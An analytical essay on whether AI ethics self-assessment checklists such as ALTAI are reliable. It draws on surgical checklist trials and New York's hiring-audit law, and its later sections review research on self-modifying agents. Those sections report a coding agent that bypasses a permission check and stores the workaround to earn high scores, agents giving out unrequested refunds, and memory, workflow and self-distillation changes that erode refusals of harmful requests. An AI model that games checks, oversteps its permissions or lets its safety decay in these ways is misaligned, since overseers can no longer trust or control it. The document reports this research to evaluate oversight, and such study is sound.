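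The survey analysis covered 115 responses. 75 respondents said they did not work with AI, and another 26 said their system was not designed to interact with people in ways that affect them or society. The survey ended there for both groups, so only 14 respondents answered the questions about trustworthiness. Two of those 14 described their system as self-learning or autonomous.

Stahl and Leach found that respondents, who decided for themselves whether to call their work AI, were unsure whether the definitions covered it. This matters more for reliability than any later disagreement, because a researcher who wrongly answers "no" at the start never reaches a question about harm.

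Some of the later answers were also hard to interpret. Three respondents said that their system was not accessible to people with a range of abilities, and one explained that the system was too far from a finished product to worry about this. That respondent meant "not yet", but in a table of results the "no" would look the same as neglect. One respondent conceded that the training data had a geographical bias but denied that this raised any issue of diversity or discrimination, and a colleague could easily have answered differently about the same data.

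Stahl and Leach acknowledge that they departed from the expert group's instructions by changing some questions, asking individuals instead of mixed teams, and not carrying out a separate fundamental rights assessment. They expect many other research projects to do much the same, which is plausible because a survey is far easier to organise than a series of meetings. Their results therefore describe an adapted form of the list. Rajamäki and colleagues cite the survey among studies that support the reliability of the tool's recommendations, but it cannot support that claim because Stahl and Leach built their own form instead of using the tool that generates the recommendations.

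For the emergency brake SMIRK, Borg and colleagues followed the advice about mixed teams more closely. Two of them drafted the answers, two more revised the draft with ethics in mind, and four from an engineering company then checked it from an industrial point of view. This probably produced better answers than any of them would have given alone. But they published only the agreed assessment, so readers cannot see where the eight disagreed. They also left out questions they thought did not apply, such as those about users forming unhealthy relationships with the system. That seems reasonable for a brake. For a more conversational product, two teams might leave out different questions, and their scores would then not cover the same topics.

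A single self-assessment can still prompt developers to act, whether or not another team would have given the same score. AgeX, the dental-age tool, scored low on human oversight, and its developers responded with a disclaimer.

| Case | Systems | Independent assessments of each | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommender (Tokas and colleagues) | 1 | 4 | Three researchers separately, two employees jointly |
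| SHAPES pilots (Rajamäki and colleagues) | 3 | 1 | The leader of each pilot |
| Human Brain Project (Stahl and Leach) | About 14 | 1 by design | Individual researchers |
| Emergency brake (Borg and colleagues) | 1, in four planned versions | 1 | Eight researchers jointly |
| AgeX | 1 | 1 | The developers |

A reliability study needs high numbers in both of the middle columns, and none of these cases has them. Health researchers do test the reliability of other kinds of questionnaire about AI. Rajamäki and colleagues describe one by Shinners and colleagues, who tested the reliability of their questionnaire on how health professionals see AI. Measuring people's opinions is easier than judging a system, but the practice of testing reliability would carry over to checklists.

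### What does a high score mean?

The SHAPES results also raise doubts about what the scores measure. Assessors rate compliance on a five-step scale, from "non-existing" (0) to "fully adequate" (4), but the scoring formula is unpublished.

One peer reviewer of *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* could not see how the diagram matched the recommendations. The researchers replied that a high score corresponds to a high number of recommendations. This is hard to reconcile with their results, because fairness drew the most recommendations (43) but transparency had the best score. Their explanation would also make a high score bad news, since it would mean that the tool had found more to improve. Robustness had the worst score, yet two of the three pilots received no recommendations about it. The researchers had used the tool on real systems and discussed the results with their partners,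 and they still struggled to explain the scores. Some of those partners could not tell from a score what to improve, and most companies would have less help.

The low robustness scores have at least two possible explanations. The preprint *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* argues that robustness is hard to substantiate through self-assessment because it takes engineering tests, security checks and monitoring, which a checklist can only prompt. A low score may therefore show that a team has little evidence, regardless of how robust the system is. The Norwegian assessments fit this explanation, since nobody there had test results. They also fit the simpler explanation that the systems were not very robust. Only testing the systems could distinguish between the two.

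Radclyffe and colleagues praised ALTAI as an "objective tool that can measure the results", although they also called questions of AI ethics inherently subjective. Turning subjective judgments into a number does not make them objective. Tokas and colleagues, by contrast, warn against reading the diagrams as objective measurements. Their study is small, but it involved actual assessments, whereas Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed the tool without comparing assessments.

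Radclyffe and colleagues also want organisations to compare their scores with their peers'. A start-up might score poorly and still have all the governance that a firm of its size needs. They point to credit ratings and car safety ratings as models. The wish is reasonable, but car safety raters crash-test every car under the same conditions, while each company that completes ALTAI applies its own standards. A one-point gap between two companies means very little if two assessors can differ by four points about the same product.

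A company faces the same difficulty when it compares one system before and after a change. Suppose its maintenance agent has rewritten some of its own instructions, and the robustness score falls from three to two. If different people did the two assessments, the second group may simply have been stricter. Using the same assessor both times removes that difference, but the assessor may not answer consistently from one month to the next. Researchers could measure this consistency, called test–retest reliability, by having people assess an unchanged system twice, some weeks apart, but neither the Norwegian study nor the SHAPES study did so. Until someone does, a company cannot tell a real change in its agent from ordinary variation in the answers.

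### Would a low score warn of trouble?

None of the work on the recommender, the healthcare pilots or the Human Brain Project compared checklist scores with later failures. SHAPES came closest to having suitable data. Its protocol called for measurements at the start, after the intervention and at a later follow-up, with questionnaires on quality of life, health literacy, ease of use and acceptance of the technology. Rajamäki and colleagues do not relate these outcomes to the ALTAI scores, and doing so would have shown very little with only three pilots.

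A proper study would have to be large, because serious failures are rare. If one system in twenty failed badly within a year, 200 systems would produce only about ten failures. Researchers would also struggle to collect the scores, because ALTAI's rules treat them as confidential to the user. Stahl and Leach note that there seems to be no mechanism for gathering experience with the list.

The results could also mislead. Organisations that monitor their systems closely will find more failures, so the most careful assessors might appear to have the worst products. A low score may lead a team to fix the problem. The system then runs without trouble and the score looks like a false alarm, even though it served its purpose. Researchers would need to record such repairs and score the system again afterwards. If the system modifies itself, they would also need to record which version they scored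 and which one failed.

Unreliable scores would limit the study further. If rating errors are random, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. At the worst-case reliability of 0.25, the limit is 0.5, so scores would explain at most a quarter of the variation in outcomes, even if the checklist contains the right questions and the researchers record every failure perfectly.

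Radclyffe and colleagues suggest that companies could also use their scores to explain a failure. A company with a low score can say that it knew of the weakness and was working on it. Provided that someone keeps the checklist up to date, a company with a high score can say that it did everything anyone could reasonably expect and will now raise its standards. This may help to preserve public trust, but it means that no failure counts as evidence against the checklist. Testing whether the scores predict anything would require treating every failure of a high-scoring system as an error in the checklist.

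### Is this the wrong test?

Defenders of ALTAI can object that the expert group meant it to make people think about their system and discuss it with each other, not to serve as a measuring instrument. Stahl and Leach see it as one way to make researchers aware of problems, alongside laws, audits and other checks, and they warn against expecting it to settle ethical questions alone. The preprint *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* reports that in the SHAPES pilots the questions led organisations to spell out previously unwritten responsibilities, and that healthcare professionals and project managers could join the discussion because the list is not purely technical.

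On this view, disagreement can be useful. Tokas and colleagues treat the diagrams as material for discussion because they show where assessors disagree or lack information. If a company gives itself four for transparency and an outsider gives it zero, the company learns something about how little outsiders can see.

The objection is fair for the questions, and it fits the disclaimers that the expert group printed with them. It is less convincing as a defence of the diagram, which gives each requirement a number and so encourages comparison. Rajamäki and colleagues suggest that ALTAI could become the standard for AI projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. According to Stahl and Leach, the programme's guidance already encourages applicants to use ALTAI when they develop procedures to detect risks and assess their level. A funder or manager who bases a decision on a score needs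 more from the tool than an interesting discussion.

People also learn little from disagreement that stays hidden. SHAPES had one respondent for each pilot, and the SMIRK researchers merged their views before publishing. A company that follows the expert group's advice will also have its team agree on a single set of answers. An easy remedy would be for each team member to answer alone first, note how sure they are, and compare answers with the others before the team settles on a joint version. Tokas and colleagues recommend documenting such differences and want the tool to let users state their confidence in each answer.

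The claim that the list helps people reflect also needs evidence. Tokas and colleagues found the process useful, but they are researchers who had chosen to study the list. When they asked the company how useful the analysis had been for evaluating the recommender's quality and functionality, it replied, "Very little useful." The company thought the questions were aimed at firms that develop their own algorithms, although it also called the method very thorough.

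A fair test would give some teams the checklist and others a blank sheet of paper, allow both the same amount of time, and count the real problems each group found. If the teams with the checklist found more, ALTAI would be useful as a prompt, however much its scores varied. Even then, an increase in an agent's oversight score from two to three would not justify a company letting it work unattended.

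## Do checklists change what organisations do?

A checklist with unreliable scores could still be worth using if the people who complete it then act differently. Evidence of this is thin for AI. In 2022, Stahl and Leach knew of more than 40 proposed impact assessments suitable for AI systems, but of little data on whether such assessments succeed. The evidence is much better in surgery, because thousands of hospitals have adopted similar short checklists and can count patient deaths.

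### Eight hospitals and one province

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its 19-item surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes what could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no sponge, needle or instrument is missing.

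Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Toronto and Seattle to Manila and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, each until discharge or for 30 days. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

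The results from individual hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, which seems to explain why wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. That share didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings may have improved teamwork, or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues couldn't fully separate these explanations, although complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room.

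*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened when a government made checklists part of ordinary practice. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. The study compared three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 operations in 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

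If deaths in Ontario had fallen as steeply as in the eight hospitals, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38%. The Ontario data are hard to reconcile with an effect of that size but are consistent with a smaller one, since the margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the observed fall was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths per 100,000 operations, which would be a worthwhile benefit from a cheap checklist.

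### Why the results differ

Ontario's hospitals may have used the checklist less than they claimed. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The surgeon Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole list in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Patients there were much less likely to die if their teams completed the list, but the comparison is biased because teams are more likely to skip it in emergencies, when patients are already in greater danger.

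*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) presents both sides of the dispute. Haynes and his colleague Atul Gawande defended the checklist, blaming the Ontario result on poor support for staff, measuring too early, and the large share of minor operations. These objections are weaker than they look. All but four of Ontario's 101 hospitals used some special intervention or educational programme, although nobody required formal team training. The Ontario researchers started measuring three months after the checklist was introduced, whereas the eight-hospital study started in the first week. Among inpatients, whose operations were generally riskier, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was again not statistically significant.

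A better explanation may be that Ontario's hospitals had less to gain. In the eight-hospital study, the death rate in the four hospitals in high-income countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could easily have been chance. The fall was larger and statistically significant in the four poorer hospitals, where basic precautions had more often been missing.

Haynes and Gawande also cite Scotland and South Carolina, where hospitals received more help. They put the fall in Scottish deaths at 39%, while *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* gives 36.6%.

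| Where | How hospitals came to use the checklist | Deaths after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Local leader, training and feedback on weak points | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario | Compulsory public reporting of use | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Scotland | Part of a national safety programme | Down by 36.6% or 39% |
| South Carolina, hospitals that finished the programme | Voluntary, with coaching and team training | Down by 22% |
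| South Carolina, whole state | Voluntary | No overall effect |
| Randomised trial in two hospitals | Start dates set by lot | No significant fall |

The best evidence for the checklist comes from Scotland, because deaths did not fall similarly among patients who did not have surgery. But the checklist was only one part of the national programme. The South Carolina hospitals that finished their programme may have been better run from the start. Haynes and Gawande largely accept this, and reply that motivated teams still need a good tool. The randomised trial found fewer complications with the checklist, but staff knew which patients had it, and the researchers left out patients whose teams had not followed it.

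Reviews of the wider literature are inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies and finds that adverse events after surgery did not improve consistently. According to *Safety of surgery*, the pooled analyses agree that complications and deaths fall with checklist use, but confidence in those analyses is "critically low". On balance, the checklist probably helps where staff start doing things they used to forget, but requiring hospitals to report that they use it is much less certain to help.

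### What surgery has that AI lacks

Even this qualified success depends on features of surgery that most AI projects lack.

Surgical teams may run a short checklist several times a day, so they get used to it and soon notice if an item wastes time. A company might complete ALTAI's 69 questions once or twice for a whole product, with different people each time.

Surgeons also know many of the ways operations go wrong, and the checklist lists an action to prevent each one. Earlier trials had shown that giving antibiotics before the first cut reduces wound infections, so a team that follows that item makes its patient safer. With ALTAI, teams mostly report whether they have a suitable measure, and they choose the measure themselves. No single action prevents unfairness the way counting sponges prevents a surgeon from leaving one inside a patient. A team may not know the main ways a new kind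 of agent can fail until the agent has failed.

Finally, surgeons see the results of their work within days. The hospital records an infected wound or a death whatever the team wrote on its form. When hiring software wrongly rejects someone, the applicant usually learns only that the employer chose another person. Discrimination shows up only when someone compares the outcomes of many applicants, and the company that holds the data may not want to make that comparison.

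Some work on AI systems resembles surgery. If a maintenance agent edits its own code every night, an engineer could run five or six fixed checks before each new version goes live, such as whether the stop control still works and whether the edit log is complete. The evidence from surgery supports short checklists like this more than long questionnaires about a whole system.

### What developers do with codes and checklists

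*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether written ethics guidance affects decisions. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical problem. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, but observed no effect when they compared these participants' answers with those of a control group.

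This is good evidence that reminding people of general principles does not change their decisions. It is weaker evidence about ALTAI, which consists of questions about particular measures, whereas a code of ethics states duties. The participants also worked alone on invented cases, with no colleague to object and no product to delay. By contrast, a team that discovers during a meeting that its system has no stop button has something specific to fix.

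Madaio, Stark and colleagues came closer to studying real checklists in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). They learned how 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies dealt with fairness, then designed a checklist with them. Fairness work often depended on individuals who cared about it and pursued it without a formal process. The practitioners thought a checklist could turn these efforts into a regular procedure and give those individuals more authority to raise concerns. They also expected company culture to limit a checklist's effect, particularly where managers reward quick releases.

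These expectations are plausible and come from practitioners who know how their companies work, but they describe only what a checklist might do. The researchers did not measure whether teams that used the finished list built fairer products, or even whether they delayed more releases. AgeX's developers did add a disclaimer after completing ALTAI, but this was easy to do and did not change the tool itself.

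### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, goes further than a voluntary checklist. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tools for racial and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The process still begins with a self-assessment, because each employer decides whether its tool falls under the law.

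That decision depends on how the employer uses the tool. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could rent the same software for ranking CVs, and only the one that gives the ranking more weight than any other criterion would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have used such tools, may have decided that the law did not apply to theirs, or may have kept an audit private. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no duty under it. Respondents to the Human Brain Project's survey decided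 for themselves whether their work counted as AI, which left a similar gap.

The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. Ratios below 0.8 are a common warning sign in US discrimination cases, and nearly all the audits reported higher ones. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool, but the result could help someone sue. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has good reason to withhold it or not to commission an audit.

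In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. It covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Among 32 companies, they found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, while the city's own department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a notice from the comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

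Seventeen possible violations among 32 companies suggest that some employers' silence in the earlier study hid real violations, though the 32 may not be typical enough to estimate a rate for the whole city. The law's independent auditors could do little about this, since they examined only the tools that employers brought to them. Outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models would have the same weakness if those companies could choose which systems to submit.

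### Can a completed checklist do harm?

Critics also argue that a checklist can be worse than useless if it wrongly convinces managers or the public that someone has dealt with a risk. Radclyffe and colleagues describe a social network that obeys the law and passes its bias checks but still damages its users' mental health. They warn that people might call such a product ethical when it is unethical.

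*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence of how false records come about. The study observed 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario between 2017 and 2019. Nurses had to record whether the team had completed the surgical checklist, and they often ticked every box before the operation began. One nurse said the task had become "really only about having the boxes checked". The nurses agreed that teams never held the final debriefing, yet the box for it was always ticked. If a nurse left a box empty, the chart might come back as an error three weeks later, when nobody could remember what had happened. Nurses could in principle answer "no", but most did not see that as a real option.

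The nurses ticked boxes ahead of the event without meaning to deceive anyone. The hospital wanted complete charts, the ministry linked the reported figures to funding, and nobody audited the figures. A company could easily create the same conditions for AI by refusing to release a product until every answer on a form is positive. ALTAI puts less pressure on staff because its results are confidential, at least until a funder or customer asks to see them. Self-modifying systems make the problem worse, because a team that vouches today for every version of itself an agent will write next month is also ticking boxes ahead of the event.

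Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, made a political version of the argument. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, he accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to gain time, distract the public, and prevent or delay effective regulation. He had worked on the group's "Red Lines" and described how pressure from within the group softened them. He still considered the resulting guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

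Metzinger was a member of the group that wrote the guidelines, so he is a good source on how the text was weakened, and the published drafts fit his account. His article is weaker evidence about the effect of checklists, because it appeared more than a year before ALTAI. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, since the EU adopted its binding AI Act in 2024. They may have delayed or weakened it, but showing that would require evidence of what legislators would have done without them.

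The hospital evidence has a similar gap. A false record causes harm only if someone believes it and takes less care as a result. Facey and colleagues show that the records were wrong, but not that patients suffered because of them, and deaths in Ontario did not rise when hospitals introduced the checklist. However, a hospital has other safeguards, and it learns about deaths even if the form is wrong. A company that deploys an unattended agent may have little to rely on besides its own records, so a false answer could go unnoticed for longer.

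### Do checklists prepare organisations for stricter rules?

Defenders of checklists argue that even an imperfect one gives an organisation written records, people with named responsibilities, and staff who know how to examine an AI system, all of which stricter oversight will need later. An inspector can do very little at a company that has no list of its AI systems and no one who can explain them.

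New York offers some support. Wright and colleagues credit the hiring law with creating business for algorithm auditors and making more information public, but consider its benefit to ordinary job seekers limited. A different law requires the city's agencies to list the algorithmic tools they use. When the state comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, a city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report contained a record number of them, according to City & State (2026). A longer list is useful to an inspector, but it may only mean that agencies are using more AI, and it doesn't show which tools they left out.

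The surgical evidence is better on this point. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed the programme reported better communication and coordination, and those that improved most also had the largest falls in deaths. Urbach and Dimick, who doubt that checklists halve the number of deaths, still want hospitals to use them because they improve teamwork and involve nurses more. But the South Carolina hospitals also received coaching and training, which a company does not get when it downloads ALTAI.

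For AI checklists, the claim rests mainly on what participants say. The practitioners who worked with Madaio expected clearer procedures, and organisations in the SHAPES pilots reportedly put responsibilities in writing. No one in either project tested whether these organisations later coped better with an inspection. Researchers could test this by comparing companies that used a checklist with similar companies that did not, once both face the same compulsory rules. They could record how long each company takes to produce its documents and how many faults inspectors find.

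Such a study might show that people who complete many checklists become good at writing acceptable answers but not at keeping the records an inspector needs. For a self-editing agent, those records are an intact edit log and test results for the version in use. A company can guard against this problem by requiring each answer to cite evidence that an outsider could examine. "We monitor the agent" would then count as an answer only if it cited the log.

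False assurance and better preparation can also occur in the same organisation. An engineering team may start keeping proper logs because of a checklist, while the directors see only the high score and stop asking questions. Publishing the answers would help outsiders, but it would also put staff under the same pressure to answer "yes" that the nurses faced. The organisation could avoid this by keeping the answers private, so that staff can admit weaknesses, and letting an outside inspector see the logs and test results.

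## How long does an assessment hold for a system that changes itself?

An assessment describes one version of a system in one setting, and it starts to go out of date as soon as the team finishes it. This was already a problem for the ordinary products in the SHAPES healthcare pilots, according to *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance*. When a system changes itself, how long an assessment holds depends on what the system changes, how often, and whether anyone notices.

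### Four routes of change

Changes to an agent's stored memory are the easiest to overlook. An agent that saves notes about past tasks and consults them later may behave differently next month, even if its model, code and version number stay the same. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a customer-service agent that learns to associate refunds with good ratings and starts offering them to customers who never asked. The problem might first show up in the company's accounts, since few teams would count a new note as a change that calls for a review.

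New tools and instructions leave more of a trace. To connect a purchasing agent to the company's bank account, an employee has to request access, and that request can trigger a review. An agent that writes its own tools needs no new access as long as they work within its existing permissions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while fixing a software fault. An engineer who compares yesterday's files with today's will find the new tool, but by then the agent may have finished the job with it.

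Retraining changes a model's weights, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a file. The people who run the training will almost certainly know it has happened, because it takes time and hardware and produces a new model, so they can easily require a review for every training run. A company that rents the model may receive a release note, or may only notice that the same service now answers differently. In either case, its checklist will still describe the old model.

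When a model helps to build its successor, the successor has a new name and a launch date, so a sensible organisation would assess it as a new product. People are more likely to miss what the earlier model contributed, such as training examples, code or the tests that the successor had to pass. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a family tree that links each version, dataset and reusable skill to whatever it came from. They caution that the tree shows only where a fault could have spread, so developers have to test the descendants to learn whether it did.

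A fault can also move from one route to another. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check, stores it as a skill and uses it to earn a high score. A model that later trains on the agent's work may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the stored skill will not remove the shortcut from that model.

### How quickly does an assessment go out of date?

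A simple model can illustrate the problem, with assumed numbers instead of measured ones. Suppose that changes which make an important answer false arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. The organisation reviews the system every T years and corrects every answer that has become false. At time t after a review, the chance that no such change has arrived is e^(−rt), so the chance that the assessment is out of date is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaging this over the interval between reviews gives the share of time for which the assessment is out of date:

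share out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With four such changes a year, the share is about 75% under yearly review and about 15% under monthly review.

| Answer-invalidating changes a year | Yearly review | Monthly review | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 75% | 15% | 4% |
| 18 | 94% | 48% | 15% |

The bottom row would fit an agent that edits itself every night, if about one edit in twenty makes an answer in its assessment false. The company would have to review the assessment about every four days to keep it out of date no more than a tenth of the time. Meeting that target takes nearly five reviews for each change that makes an answer false, whatever the rate of change.

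A company can also review its system whenever someone notices a change, so r needs to count only the changes that go unnoticed. For many companies, a good alert would cost less than a committee that meets twice a week. If the alert let engineers catch and deal with 16 of those 18 changes immediately, monthly reviews would leave the assessment out of date for about 8% of the time instead of 48%.

The model assumes that a review takes no time, which makes assessments look more reliable than they are. If a team takes five days to complete the checklist, the agent in the bottom row has about a one-in-five chance of making an answer false before the team finishes.

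The formula also assumes that changes arrive independently, but one change often causes others. When a vendor replaces its model, an agent may rewrite its notes and tools to suit the new one. If a year's four changes come in a single burst, the assessment will usually be out of date for less of the year than the formula predicts. But several answers will then become wrong at once, perhaps including the one about the safeguard meant to catch the other failures. Reviews can cause changes too. If engineers fix faults after each review and the agent adapts to the fixes, most changes will arrive just after the review, and the assessment will be wrong for nearly all the time until the next one.

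Acceleration is a bigger problem, because r rises as a system gets better at changing itself. If r starts at four a year and doubles every year, monthly reviews would leave the assessment out of date 15% of the time at first and about 45% of the time two years later. If the company estimated r from last year's log, the estimate would be too low.

### What happens to safety when agents change themselves?

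The formula does not estimate how wrong an outdated answer might be. Shao and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments on this, covering memory, tools, workflows and retraining. In one, a coding agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change. A checklist answer that cited the first refusal rate would have been true when the team wrote it but badly misleading three rounds later.

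The decline can be sudden or gradual. In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every tenth round. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed, though the timing is uncertain because each test was so small. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By contrast, two small models that trained on coding tasks they had created themselves gradually became less safe over 200 training steps. Periodic tests are a reasonable way to catch a gradual decline, but a sudden collapse may happen just after a test and go undetected until the next one.

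A change to an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps it follows, can look harmless but make the agent less safe. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve a coding agent over 20 rounds. The winning workflow made three separate attempts at each task and combined them into a final answer. A reviewer who read this workflow would probably have approved it, but with it the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The researchers found that the final step tended to favour the more detailed attempt, which is sensible for ordinary coding tasks but harmful when the request is for malware.

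Their results on tools are weaker evidence of decline. Across 25 pairs of tasks, agents built on eight leading models created or used tools unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. These rates are a good reason to check every tool an agent writes, but they cannot show that agents become less safe without a comparison over time.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories distract a model from its safety training simply because they make the prompt longer. The researchers gave agents built on seven models memories that came only from harmless tasks, such as finding their way around websites, and then asked them to do harmful ones. Every agent carried out more of the harmful tasks than before. In one browser test, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a version where the memory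 kept growing during use, GPT-4o reached 51%, but only 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with equally long padding.

The content of the memories therefore seems to matter much more than their length. The memories recorded how to complete tasks, and because those tasks were harmless, the agents had no chance to learn when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused some harmless requests.

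The largest decline came from retraining. In self-distillation, a model answers a question with an extra hint in its prompt, then trains to give the same answer without the hint. In the recursive form, each new model becomes the teacher for the next round. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used the recursive form on 20 harmful requests that the original models had refused or answered safely. One of the hints was just the word "Excellent". On 440 other harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. Performance in mathematics and following instructions held up, so a company that repeated only its old capability tests would not have noticed the problem.

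These figures are close to a worst case. The researchers picked the stage of training with the highest harm scores, and randomly generated harmless requests did not produce the effect. They found harmless requests that did only by searching with the help of a model that had already become unsafe. The experiment shows that self-training on safe answers can undo a model's safety, but not how often ordinary self-training does so.

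The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a self-improving coding system, is a more encouraging case. It started with one simple agent that ran on a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each cycle, an agent studied its own test logs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system tested the resulting agent on programming problems and kept it in an archive if it could still edit code. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, up from 20% at the start. It also did better when the researchers gave it a different model or a different set of problems, so the gains were not limited to one test.

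The researchers kept the agents in isolated environments, monitored their scores and code changes, and found no harmful behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but monitoring code is a weaker check than measuring refusals before and after the changes, and the workflow experiment also produced code that looked innocent. The pace is also a concern for anyone using a checklist, because a run took about two weeks, which works out to a new version roughly every four hours.

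*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds reports of declining safety for every route of self-modification that researchers have examined, though almost all of this work covers text and code. The literature probably exaggerates how common these declines are, because researchers who look for one are more likely to publish if they find it. Simple remedies have helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. An organisation would therefore be wise to repeat its safety tests whenever an agent changes itself, and to treat the earlier results as expired until then.

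### How much of AI research does AI now lead?

The best available figures on models helping to build their successors come from a developer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this August figure was up from less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

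The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person is involved. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration between Claude and staff, and none of the measured work reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. In the post introducing the index, the company notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so it was assessing itself with help from the kind of system under assessment. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a high figure might help Anthropic sell Claude but might also encourage new rules that the company doesn't want.

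Doing a large share of the work also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude's part now took no time while everything else took as long as before, the whole would run only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Anthropic would also have to complete the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. That may be happening, but the index measures who does the work, not how quickly the results improve, so it is not evidence of a sustained doubling of progress.

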